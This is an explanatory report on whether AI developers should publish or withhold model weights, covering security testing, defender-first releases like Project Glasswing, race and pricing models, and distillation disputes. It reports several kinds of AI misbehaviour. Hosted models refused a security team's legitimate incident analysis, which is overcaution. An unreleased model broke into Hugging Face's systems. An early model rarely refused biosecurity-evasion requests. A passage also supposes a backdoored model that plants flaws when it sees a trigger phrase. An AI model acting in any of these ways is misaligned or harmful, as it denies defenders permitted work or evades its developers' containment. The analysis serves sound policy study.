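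The protection from leaving viruses out of the training data is not permanent either. Black and colleagues reported later in 2025 that further training restored some of Evo 2's missing ability. The omission also hinders defenders, because vaccine developers work on the missing viruses. A model developer could give them a more complete model through hosted access, but would again have to decide whom to trust.

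A language model can also make up for data left out of its training by looking things up. Wallace and colleagues found that most of the altered gpt-oss's gains in biology came from browsing the web and no longer refusing requests. Leaving data out of training may therefore protect best against dangerous information that is hard to find online.

### The security case for publishing weights

Published weights let anyone test a model without asking the company that made it. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Bengio and colleagues think wider access makes it more likely, but not certain, that somebody will find harmful flaws. Nobody seems to have measured how many more flaws outsiders find in open-weight models than in comparable closed ones.

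Outsiders can test closed models too, if the company lets them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes three weeks of testing an OpenAI model before its release on 17 November, including a version without biological safeguards. SecureBio found that an early version, running without OpenAI's separate filters, rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. Even before that, the model had refused these requests when the filters and other safeguards were on.

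Testers found this flaw before release, when OpenAI could still correct it in every copy. But a company that controls access chooses its testers, and METR's review of gpt-oss shows that it can also limit what they study and publish. A developer could get some of both benefits by giving independent testers full access, fixing what they find, and only then publishing the weights.

Access to the weights might matter most for finding deliberately hidden behaviour. Suppose a model inserts a security flaw into the software it writes only when a request contains one particular phrase out of a million possibilities. A tester with hosted access who tries 10,000 of them has a 1 per cent chance of finding the right one. Someone with the weights can also examine the model's internal calculations, which might reveal the behaviour without the phrase.

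Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders examine its internal calculations for harmful behaviour, but the security benefit of this is so far mostly a hope. Bengio and colleagues describe a proof of concept in which examining a language model's internal calculations helped to identify harmful behaviour, but such methods are uncommon and nobody has shown that they can compete with ordinary tests. A company that doesn't publish its weights can use these methods on its own models, as Anthropic began to do in 2025. But if the company had planted the harmful behaviour itself, perhaps on a government's orders, its customers would need outsiders to find it.

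Publishing weights also lets others add hidden behaviour to a model. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through several groups that modify and share them, any of which could insert a flaw. A user who downloads an altered copy from a stranger may therefore take a bigger risk than one who pays a company for access.

The case for local use is stronger because it depends less on anyone's good behaviour. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can analyse patient records without sending them to an AI company. AI Frontiers says that customers of a closed model have only the company's promise of privacy, while running an open model gives them a technical assurance. That assurance depends on the hospital's own security, and a small clinic might protect its records less well than a large company would.

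Users of a hosted model can all lose access at once, whereas a downloaded copy keeps working. Aid agencies lost FEWS NET's forecasts, for example, when the American government froze its funding. Central control also lets a single mistake reach every user, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update, although it let OpenAI correct the mistake for everyone.

Publishing weights does not completely remove this danger, because many users can depend on the same model without depending on the same company. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to AI Frontiers. Bengio and colleagues warn that flaws in an original model can carry over into systems developers build on it.

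In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They acknowledged that such models carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Open models have helped in at least one case, when Hugging Face used them to investigate a break-in after the safeguards on closed models blocked its work. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have a commercial interest in open models because they sell computing power or chips that the models run on. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign.

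## Whom withholding a model delays

Developers who withhold a model usually say that this gives the people who maintain software, hospitals and power grids time to fix weaknesses before criminals can use the model to find them. That works only if the delay mainly affects criminals. A hostile state can often get a substitute, but a volunteer who maintains free software may not be able to.

### When secrecy gives adversaries a lead

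Commey compares how quickly each side finds a substitute for a withheld model. Well-resourced adversaries find an adequate one at a rate of λS per year, and distributed defenders at a rate of λD. A group's weekly chance of success stays constant until it succeeds, so its average wait is one divided by its rate. Commey's starting values are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, giving average waits of about 13 and 17 months. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, such as theft and a rival's release, their rates add up.

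Commey then counts how many years each group has the capability, giving later years less weight. With a discount rate ρ, a group with rate λ can expect λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)) discounted years. If ρ is 0.35, having the capability from today counts as 1/0.35, or about 2.86, discounted years. Under secrecy, adversaries expect 2.088 discounted years and defenders 1.905, so withholding the model gives adversaries an advantage of about 0.18 discounted years, or roughly two months. Because the expected number of discounted years rises with λ, adversaries have the advantage exactly when λS is greater than λD. If the developer published the weights and both groups could use them at once, neither would have a lead.

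At the same rates, defenders would gain more than adversaries from publication after a year of secrecy. By then, adversaries would have a 61 per cent chance of having found a substitute, and defenders a 50 per cent chance. Publishing the weights would raise both chances to 100 per cent, adding 39 points for adversaries and 50 for defenders.

### Why a lead does not decide the matter

Opportunistic misusers have almost no substitutes for the model, so publishing its weights gives them nearly the whole capability. A developer could conclude that withholding the model gives a hostile state a two-month advantage and still prefer secrecy, because publishing would equip thousands of petty criminals. Nobody can recall published weights, either, if releasing them turns out to be a mistake.

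Adversaries and defenders may also differ in how much they can do with the model. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, at rates of 2 and 0.5, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries. After a year, publication adds 0.68 units of capability for adversaries and 0.61 for defenders. In another example, defenders find substitutes faster, at a rate of 1.5 against 0.2 for adversaries, and publication adds almost four times as much capability for adversaries as for defenders.

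Secrecy is hardest to justify when the state it is meant to delay already has an equally good model. Withholding the model then does not delay that state, and it takes a tool away from defenders. It makes sense only if the opportunistic misuse and lasting harm it prevents outweigh the protection defenders lose.

Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards was best in 44 per cent of them, a defender-first release in 31 per cent, permanent hosted access in 18 per cent, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7 per cent. The combinations are invented, so these percentages aren't the odds that a policy is right. When Commey let the assumptions vary more widely, hosted access rose to 32 per cent and safeguarded weights fell to 33. Hosted access was best in 2.5 per cent of the cases with the least petty misuse and 38 per cent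 of those with the most.

### When a defender-first release gives a real head start

A defender-first release tries to give defenders the model without giving it to criminals. The developer admits allied users now and publishes after a period τ. The allied users get a real head start only if they finish putting protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes. If they finish at a rate μ, Commey shows that the chance of this is

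μ / (μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ)).

The first part is the chance that defenders would beat adversaries if the developer never published. The second is the chance that at least one of these groups succeeds before the window closes.

Suppose the window lasts a year. If defenders need about five months on average (μ = 2.5) and adversaries need just over a year to find a substitute (λS = 0.95), defenders have about a 70 per cent chance of a head start. If defenders need two years (μ = 0.5) and adversaries three months (λS = 4), the chance is 11 per cent. Withholding the model indefinitely would raise these chances only to 72 per cent and just over 11 per cent. Doubling the defenders' speed in the first case, with the one-year window, would raise the chance to 84 per cent, so a developer might do better to pay for engineers than to lengthen the window.

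The formula covers one typical defender and omits everyone to whom the developer did not give access. If the allied users look after half of the computers at risk, a 70 per cent chance of a head start protects, on average, about 35 per cent of all the computers at risk.

### The race between patching and attacking

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models what the two sides do during such a window. The AI developer moves first, by deciding when each side gets the new model, whereas in the airport games the defender moved first. A defender and an attacker then race over the same software flaws for 48 weeks. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker only has to find the flaw, either directly or by working out what a shipped patch fixes, and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage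 of the flaw. The attacker can then use the exploit every week, but it does less damage as more users install the patch.

Each week each side tries one step, and its AI model determines its chance of success. Nobody has measured those chances. Landolt and colleagues took estimates from GPT-5.1, a language model that was given benchmark results and told to answer as five security experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. The table uses the average estimates to show how long each side would need for a single flaw, if the attacker doesn't wait for a patch to copy.

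| Who has which model | Attacker's average time to a working exploit | Defender's average time to ship a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Both have Claude Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

In the full game, giving both sides better models helped defenders only slightly. As the shared model improved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's loss fell only from 13.8 to 13.2, where one unit is roughly a week of damage from a flaw that no user has patched. Both sides got faster, but users didn't install patches any sooner, so attackers had more weeks to do damage.

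Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's lead to the defender's extra steps. Their estimates suggest a second cause. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, the weekly chance of writing an exploit rose more than sixfold, while the chances of writing and testing a patch rose about threefold. If Mythos Preview were no better than Opus 4.6 at writing exploits, both sides would need about ten weeks, so the attacker's lead depends heavily on a single guess by GPT-5.1 about Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits.

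The best policy in the game was to give Mythos Preview to the defender 24 weeks before the attacker. Compared with immediate publication, this cut the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 and the defender's loss by about 3.5. When the two sides competed over one flaw instead of two, the best head start was 12 weeks. Landolt and colleagues also varied the estimates to reflect how much the five "experts" disagreed, and giving the defender some head start was best in 80 to 95 per cent of runs, depending on which two models they compared.

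The direction of this result seems more reliable than the number of weeks, which depends on what each week of delay costs the developer. That cost cannot be determined from public data. Landolt and colleagues chose a value from the range in which the best window is neither zero nor the whole period, which made an intermediate answer likely. The game also leaves out petty criminals, defenders without access during the window, and any way for the attacker to get a substitute in that time. The last omission matters because, with Commey's starting values, the chance that a defender finishes within 24 weeks and before adversaries find a substitute is 58 per cent.

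### What happened in Project Glasswing

Anthropic began the best-known defender-first release on 7 April 2026. Its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic argued that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely, so it admitted about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, to Project Glasswing.

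Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, got the clearest benefit. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes Mozilla's announcement that one Firefox release fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview. An earlier collaboration using Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. The model's advantage was speed, which would also help an attacker with a few skilled people who wants the output of a hundred.

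Mozilla controls its own code and can send updates straight to its users. If such an organisation takes a month on average to find and fix a flaw, Commey's formula gives it a 92 per cent chance of a head start within a 24-week window, with adversaries at 0.95.

Volunteers who maintain open-source software were much slower. By 22 May they had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include patched flaws. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic also pointed out that it was still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing flaws before disclosure.

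Five months later the backlog was larger. Anthropic (2026) reported on its public dashboard that by 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 flaws of all severities across 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, up from 1,596 and 97 in May. Between those dates it disclosed about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three, though Anthropic may have missed some patches. If maintainers patch 12 per cent of flaws within six months and continue at that pace, a given patch would have about a 9 per cent chance of arriving before both an adversary's substitute for the withheld model and a public release after 24 weeks. The true pace is probably faster, because many of the reports were recent.

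*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, is harsher. It compares 37,966 findings with only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger covers less than a fifth of the findings, which helps explain why it shows fewer fixes than the dashboard. The 37,966 findings also seem to be what Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls candidates, meaning every crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. The ratio therefore exaggerates the failure.

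Garrity's evidence about false reports is stronger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, describes how the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the first 34, he rejected 19 as not being security flaws and rated six as minor, while the other nine were still awaiting a decision. By October Anthropic's reviewers had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, and the company had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything. Every false report takes time that a maintainer could have spent on a patch.

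The game fits this experience fairly well. Landolt and colleagues found that the frequency of successful attacks depended most on how quickly defenders wrote and tested patches, and Anthropic likewise says that finding flaws no longer limits progress. Jim Reavis, who leads the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, warned in TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* that a patch also gives attackers a "complete blueprint" for an exploit. Users who are slow to update may therefore be in more danger just after a patch is released than just before.

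Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws he could trace to Anthropic, and he thinks this shows that the company exaggerated the danger. It may, but attackers would also have exploited few of the flaws if Anthropic had kept the model from them and partners had patched in time, so the figure doesn't show whether the head start worked or was unnecessary.

A 24-week window from 7 April would have ended on 22 September. In late May Anthropic said it intended to release Mythos within weeks, and in June it admitted more organisations (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). By 21 August it was offering to scan customers' code with a newer model, Mythos 5, giving them the results but not direct access to the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). This reaches more defenders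 without giving them a general hacking tool, although each still needs somebody to fix what the scan finds.

### When hosted models refused to help defenders

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. According to Commey, the company's security team had a record of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker and wanted to use AI models to reconstruct what had happened. The team first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the models refused because the requests contained real attack commands and malicious code, which the safeguards treated as an attempt to attack someone. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. This also kept the evidence, including information about stolen credentials, away from outside AI companies.

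OpenAI concluded from its investigation in August that the main driver of the break-in was an unreleased research model, which nobody outside the company could have obtained. The break-in happened during internal hacking tests with reduced safeguards. Withholding a model doesn't protect the public from it if its developer can't contain it.

Hugging Face advised keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a tested open-weight model ready for work that they reject. It did not name the companies whose models refused, and nobody has repeated the analysis with both kinds of model to compare them. The case does not show that open weights would have prevented the attack, or that hosted models are useless to defenders.

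That advice suits a company with its own servers and AI engineers. A small hospital may have neither, and some open-weight models are too large for it to run anyway. The developer of Kimi K3, for example, recommends at least 64 specialised chips. The hospital might do better with a hosted model that has an emergency mode for people whose identity the provider has already checked. Anthropic similarly lets security professionals apply to use its models without some of the safeguards against hacking. Commey suggests limiting emergency access to a single incident and keeping records that nobody can secretly alter, because a criminal who stole a defender's password would otherwise have the same privileges.

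### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Commey reports AISI's estimate from July 2026 that the leading open-weight models, such as the one Hugging Face used, match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI's earlier estimate of the gap, based on tests between January and September 2025, was six to ten months.

Open models can be much cheaper to use. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack on a computer network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures exclude staff, access to a target and the other costs of a real attack. AISI ran only a few such simulations and considers them weaker evidence than its 70 shorter tasks.

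If the gap stays at four to seven months, the 24-week window that Landolt and colleagues favour would last about as long as the leading closed model's advantage. But the gap is only the time until a comparable model appears, and a criminal might need months more to use it. Other closed models can catch up sooner. AISI has since rated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about level with Mythos Preview on its hacking tests.

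A rival's open-weight release also reaches defenders, which changes Commey's comparison. If such a release arrives after six months on average, it adds 2 to both rates, making them 2.95 for adversaries and 2.70 for defenders, and the adversaries' advantage under secrecy shrinks from 0.18 discounted years to 0.02. The original developer could then withhold its model without delaying defenders much more than adversaries. Withholding it would also achieve less, since petty criminals could download the rival's model too.

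### Theft, exclusion and the power of the gatekeeper

Theft is the worst way for secrecy to fail, because it gives the model to the thief but not to outside defenders. Suppose theft accounts for 0.2 of the adversaries' rate of 0.95. Preventing theft would then cut their lead from 0.18 to 0.04 discounted years without giving the model to anyone. A developer that says it is withholding a model for safety therefore has a strong reason to spend heavily on protecting the weights.

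A company that uses its model to search for flaws builds up a list of them. In May Anthropic had confirmed 827 serious flaws in open-source software that it had not yet reported to the software's maintainers. Somebody who stole that list would not need the model to find those flaws. Reporting the flaws faster would shorten the list but overload the maintainers.

Admitting more partners protects more people but also gives criminals more ways to get access. If each partner has a 0.2 per cent chance per year of letting an outsider use its account, the chance that at least one does is about 10 per cent with 50 partners and 33 per cent with 200. The developer can close a misused account only after noticing the misuse. Neither Commey nor Landolt and colleagues include leaks from partners in their calculations.

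People outside a defender-first release share some of its benefits. Every Firefox user gets Mozilla's fixes, and Anthropic chose partners whose software many others rely on. Those left out are worst off when they depend on code that no partner maintains, such as a regional hospital's records system. They also have to install the patches that result from everyone else's discoveries. The Cloud Security Alliance expected security teams to be overwhelmed at first and warned that attackers would benefit disproportionately, according to IT Brew's *CSA warns IT pros to prepare for 'flood of vulnerabilities'* (2026).

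Anthropic itself chose the first partners to get access and planned to choose more together with "critical partners", including the American government and its allies. A bank in a country on bad terms with Washington might reasonably doubt that it would ever be chosen, and might turn to a Chinese open-weight model instead. A government could also press the company to give government hackers early access. Commey's starting values assume no harm from political interference, security breaches at the provider or widespread outages. When Commey raised the assumed harm to the top of its range, the share of cases in which permanent hosted access was best fell from about 26 to 13 per cent.

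Outsiders also find it hard to check whether the secrecy is necessary. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that Anthropic withheld details and expected people to trust it, and he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Some sceptics called the restrictions marketing. Anthropic has a good reason not to describe flaws that nobody has patched yet. Mozilla could test the model on its own browser and AISI could run its own evaluations, but programmers without access had to judge from other people's reports whether the model was too dangerous for them to use.

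## Why companies publish or withhold their models

A company that withholds a model for safety usually still sells access to it, so outsiders can't easily tell whether safety or money mattered more. Companies that publish weights also have commercial reasons, which depend on what else they sell.

### What a developer earns by keeping a model closed

The developer of a closed model can charge for every use of it. Anyone with enough servers can host a published model, and competition among hosts pushes the price down towards the cost of computing, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies that found open-weight models cost 70 to 90 per cent less to use than closed models of similar ability.

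Suppose 1,000 hospitals could use a model, and the most each would pay is spread evenly between nothing and $100,000 a year. Serving one hospital costs $10,000 a year. A developer with the only such model earns most by charging $55,000, which attracts 450 hospitals and makes about $20 million a year. If it published the weights, competing hosts would bring the price down to about $10,000 and 900 hospitals would use the model, but the developer would make nothing from it.

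Hosted access also gives the developer a record of customers' requests, which helps it decide what to improve. It lets the developer fix a released model whose behavior embarrasses the company, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

How long the income lasts depends on how soon a cheap substitute appears. Suppose a model cost $500 million to train and earns $100 million a month until then. With a lead of four months it loses $100 million, and with a lead of seven months it makes $200 million. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months. If the gap is similar for ordinary business uses, a small change in it could decide whether training a leading model is profitable.

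### What a developer gains by publishing

Publishing makes more sense for a company that sells something people use alongside the model, which economists call a complement. Suppose the hospitals' developer also rents out computers, and publishing the weights would bring it $25 million a year in profit from hospitals that switch from other cloud companies. It would lose $20 million in fees but still gain nearly $5 million overall. Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's cloud services are complements to other companies' models too.

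Meta earns its money from advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in one recent quarter, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said in 2024 that releasing the Llama models did not undercut Meta's revenue the way it would for companies that sell access to their models, Fortune (2025) reported. A free model also forces those companies to cut their prices.

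A developer that is behind its rivals has a further reason to publish. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor quoted in GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed*, points out that the company benefits from improvements made by outsiders it did not have to hire, which particularly helps one trying to catch up. Outsiders seem to prefer models they can download and alter freely. According to the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, Chinese open-weight models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 per cent for American ones. Among the larger releases, 81 per cent of the Chinese models had very permissive licences, against 29 per cent of the American ones.

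### When a company's interest differs from everyone else's

In the hospital example, a developer that sells nothing else would lose $20 million a year by publishing the weights. Hospitals would gain $30 million a year, because some would pay less and 450 more could afford the model. The developer therefore keeps the model closed, although publishing it would leave people $10 million a year better off overall. This reasoning applies only to a model that already exists. If developers had to publish every model, some would not pay to train them.

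A company can also publish too readily. Suppose criminals used the free copy to do $30 million of damage a year. The developer with the cloud business would still gain nearly $5 million by publishing, because it would bear none of the damage. Hospitals would gain $30 million, the other cloud companies would lose $25 million, and the victims would lose $30 million, for an overall loss of about $20 million. If the developer had to compensate the victims, it would keep the model closed.

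One company can therefore be too secretive with a model that another would release too openly, and neither company's choice is good evidence of how dangerous the model is.

### A race in which the laggards open first

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, leave revenue out and ask when a developer that only wants to win a technological race would open its model. Each developer i has a position d_i, which is how far it would get without help from anyone's openness. If it opens its model, it gains δ_i, because outsiders fix bugs, extend the model or come to work for it. Each rival j gains Δ_ij from studying the model and building on it. Developer i ends up at

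μ_i = d_i + δ_i a_i + Σ Δ_ji a_j,

where a is 1 for a developer that opens and 0 for one that stays closed, and the sum runs over the other developers. Because Mladenovic and colleagues assume that the winner takes all, each developer wants the largest possible gap between its own position and that of its best rival. It opens if δ_i is larger than the improvement that opening brings to the best rival's position.

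Mladenovic and colleagues give no numbers, so suppose the leading developer is at 100, a chaser is at 95 and a laggard is at 80, and each would gain 4 by opening its own model. The leader's model would be worth 10 to each of the others, and the chaser's 6. The laggard's would be worth only 1 to the leader and 3 to the chaser, because they already know most of what is in it. The table gives each developer's position, with the gap to its best rival in brackets.

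| Who opens | Leader | Chaser | Laggard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 (+5) | 95 (−5) | 80 (−20) | 275 |
| Leader only | 104 (−1) | 105 (+1) | 90 (−15) | 299 |
| Chaser only | 106 (+7) | 99 (−7) | 86 (−20) | 291 |
| Laggard only | 101 (+3) | 98 (−3) | 84 (−17) | 283 |
| Everyone | 111 (−1) | 112 (+1) | 100 (−12) | 323 |

If all three companies keep their models closed, only the laggard does better by opening. Once it has opened, no company gains by changing course alone, so this outcome is a Nash equilibrium. The leader would lose first place by opening.

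Total progress is 283 in the equilibrium, compared with 323 when every developer releases its model openly. Mladenovic and colleagues claim that an equilibrium maximises total progress if each developer opens its model exactly when its own gain is at least as large as the improvement in its best rival. The example meets that condition but doesn't reach the maximum, so the claim can't be right as stated. When every gain is positive, each additional open release adds to total progress, but developers racing each other ignore most of the benefit they could give others.

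They also let developers open their models partially, for instance by publishing weights without the training code, and prove that at least one equilibrium then exists. Suppose the laggard's model were worth 10 to the chaser instead of 3. Opening it completely would lift the chaser past the leader to 105, which would hurt the laggard more than it helped. The laggard would do best to open its model about 56 per cent of the way, where the chaser draws level with the leader.

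The model explains why the developers of the strongest systems mostly keep them closed, and it predicts that a laggard will become more secretive if it takes the lead. But nobody has measured the gains it depends on. It also gives the laggard a higher payoff for finishing 17 behind instead of 20, although both are losses in a winner-takes-all race.

### What bond investors made of open and closed releases

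Björkegren looked for signs that investors expect open and closed models to affect the economy differently. He took 47 releases by eight developers between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open and 24 closed, and measured how American government bond yields moved from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets, and it rises when the bond's price falls.

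Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. For a bond yielding 4.25 per cent, a rise of 0.15 points cuts the price by about 2.5 per cent. Whether a model was open or closed explained the movements better than its quality or its distance behind the best model. Among open models, having a Chinese developer made no clear difference.

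One theory is that people save less if they expect to be much richer or expect humanity to die out, so yields rise when either seems more likely. If so, investors thought open releases made an extreme future more likely and closed releases made it less likely. Björkegren also suggests a simpler explanation. Open models let many ordinary firms build their own AI systems, and those firms may have to borrow, whereas big technology companies can use their own cash.

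The results could also be a coincidence. The 47 periods of 31 trading days total more than 1,400 days but fall within a span of about 700, so most days belong to more than one release. Björkegren allows for this by assuming that the effects of overlapping releases add up. But OpenAI published gpt-oss and launched its closed model GPT-5 in the same week of August 2025, and nobody can say which moved the bond market that month. The rise after open releases is less certain than the fall after closed ones, and in some of his tests he couldn't distinguish it from the general trend.

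Share prices would be better evidence of the companies' own incentives. Björkegren found signs that shares in large American technology companies did worse around open releases than around closed ones in 2023 and 2024, as one would expect if free models threaten the companies' profits, but the figures were too noisy to rely on.

### Meta and OpenAI change course

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and somebody leaked them a week later. That July it let anyone download Llama 2. By July 2025 Zuckerberg was more cautious about publishing, and Meta kept its next flagship, Muse Spark, closed when it launched in 2026. On 10 August Meta published Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model distilled from Muse, and on 15 October it published a version of Muse Spark.

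Zuckerberg gave a political reason for publishing. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Meta published with Muse Glimmer, he rejected the idea that the only safe path for AI is an extreme concentration of power. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and no mention of advertising. The omission doesn't make him insincere, but advertising is the reason Meta can afford to publish.

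Being behind its competitors also gives Meta a motive to publish its models. According to the blog post *Why I don't trust Mark Zuckerberg and his "AI future for everyone"*, most analysts put its models in a third tier, with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the first and xAI in the second. But Meta was behind, and funded by advertising, both when it closed Muse Spark and when it opened it, so neither motive explains why it changed course.

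How little Meta had to lose may better explain why it released Muse Spark Open in October. The release came only days after Meta announced a newer closed model, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *Meta yeni "açık ağırlıklı" yapay zeka modeli Muse Spark Open'ı tanıttı*. Meta could therefore publish the older model without giving away its best. The licence has limited commercial terms, while Muse Glimmer's puts few restrictions on use. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reported that the model met the company's own safety thresholds for release, but Meta published the weights before the full evaluation report, which it promised for later.

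When OpenAI was founded in 2015, it planned to encourage its researchers to publish their code, and it released its first language model openly. Starting with GPT-3, it kept the weights secret, citing the harm that stronger models could do. Björkegren notes that some observers suspected a commercial motive, because the secrecy began around the time the models became worth selling. The timing fits both explanations, since stronger models are both more dangerous and more valuable.

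OpenAI gave away gpt-oss and kept a better model to sell. It probably lost few sales by doing this, and it gave people who wanted to download a model an alternative to Chinese models.

### The dispute over distillation

A rival can distil a closed model by sending millions of questions through its API and training its own model on the answers. Companies also distil their own models, as Meta did to make Muse Glimmer. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

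In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which reportedly matched leading American models on some tasks at a fraction of the cost. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had built it by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Moonshot denied this, and several AI researchers doubted that it was technically plausible, according to GZERO Media. In September the National Security Agency and other American agencies warned of "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese firms.

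Outsiders can't check the accusation against Moonshot. Anthropic's logs could show suspicious requests but not how the answers were used. Moonshot's training records could show that, but they are private. Both companies also have a stake in the result. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the American government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). A finding that Moonshot copied would make its achievement look less impressive.

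If distillation works as well as its critics fear, closing a model protects it less than it seems to, because customers can still use its answers to train a rival model. A developer could limit each customer's queries or refuse suspicious accounts, but doing so would turn away some honest customers. The Manhattan Institute says that the leading laboratories keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation. That fear is a better reason to withhold a current model than an old one, whose answers are less useful to a rival.

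### The letter of July 2026 and who signed it

Kimi K3's release led the American government to consider restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Besides its security argument, the letter claims that open weights lower prices, give customers control of their data and keep a few companies from controlling a critical technology. It describes distillation as a widely used technique and asks for targeted laws against unlawful copying instead of broad limits.

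None of the first 25 companies to sign the open-weights letter sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. They included companies that sell chips, servers and cloud services, the website Hugging Face, and investors in start-ups that would rather not pay a closed developer's prices. One would expect this if companies favour openness in other companies' products. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that the three most prominent companies that did not sign, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had the most to gain from a crackdown on open weights.

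OpenAI and Google then signed the letter over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), and by 3 August it had more than 270 signatories. Both companies sell closed models, so their self-interest in signing isn't obvious, but the letter commits nobody to publishing anything. Both already had small open-weight models, and Google also rents out computers to run other people's models. Refusing would have exposed them to the charge that they wanted the government to remove their competitors.

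Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered critics in a post on the company's website, writing that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals or the Chinese army. Instead, he asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

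He agreed with the letter about competition and customers' control, but he did not accept that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where he feared that a model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He wanted to settle such questions by testing each model.

Two of his three measures would also help Anthropic commercially by slowing its Chinese rivals and making its models harder to copy. The third would burden Anthropic too, but it would probably burden open developers more, because their models could fail once testers removed the safeguards. Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make him wrong about the danger, just as Nvidia's chip sales don't make the letter wrong about competition.

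### Trading antitrust relief for scheduled releases

The Manhattan Institute suggests a way to make leading laboratories publish more. American developers want to cooperate against theft and distillation, but competition law makes this risky, so they have asked Congress for a safe harbor that would legally protect companies that do. Under the institute's proposal, a laboratory that uses this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each passes an independent risk evaluation. Other companies could then plan around American releases, which are now voluntary and irregular.

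In the race model, a joint commitment could lead two laboratories to open their models when neither would do so alone. Suppose two American laboratories are level at 100, and each would gain 4 by opening its own model and 10 from access to the other's. A laboratory that opened alone would trail its rival 104 to 110, so neither does. If both open, each reaches 114.

The difficulty is that a competitor outside the agreement can also benefit from the published models. A Chinese laboratory at 95 that gained 10 from each American model would reach 115 and take the lead without publishing anything. If the Americans instead published older models worth only 6 to anyone else, they would reach 110 and the Chinese laboratory 107. The Manhattan Institute acknowledges the problem. It says the releases must be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and no threat to existing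 firms' intellectual property, and it thinks a narrow range of models meets these conditions.

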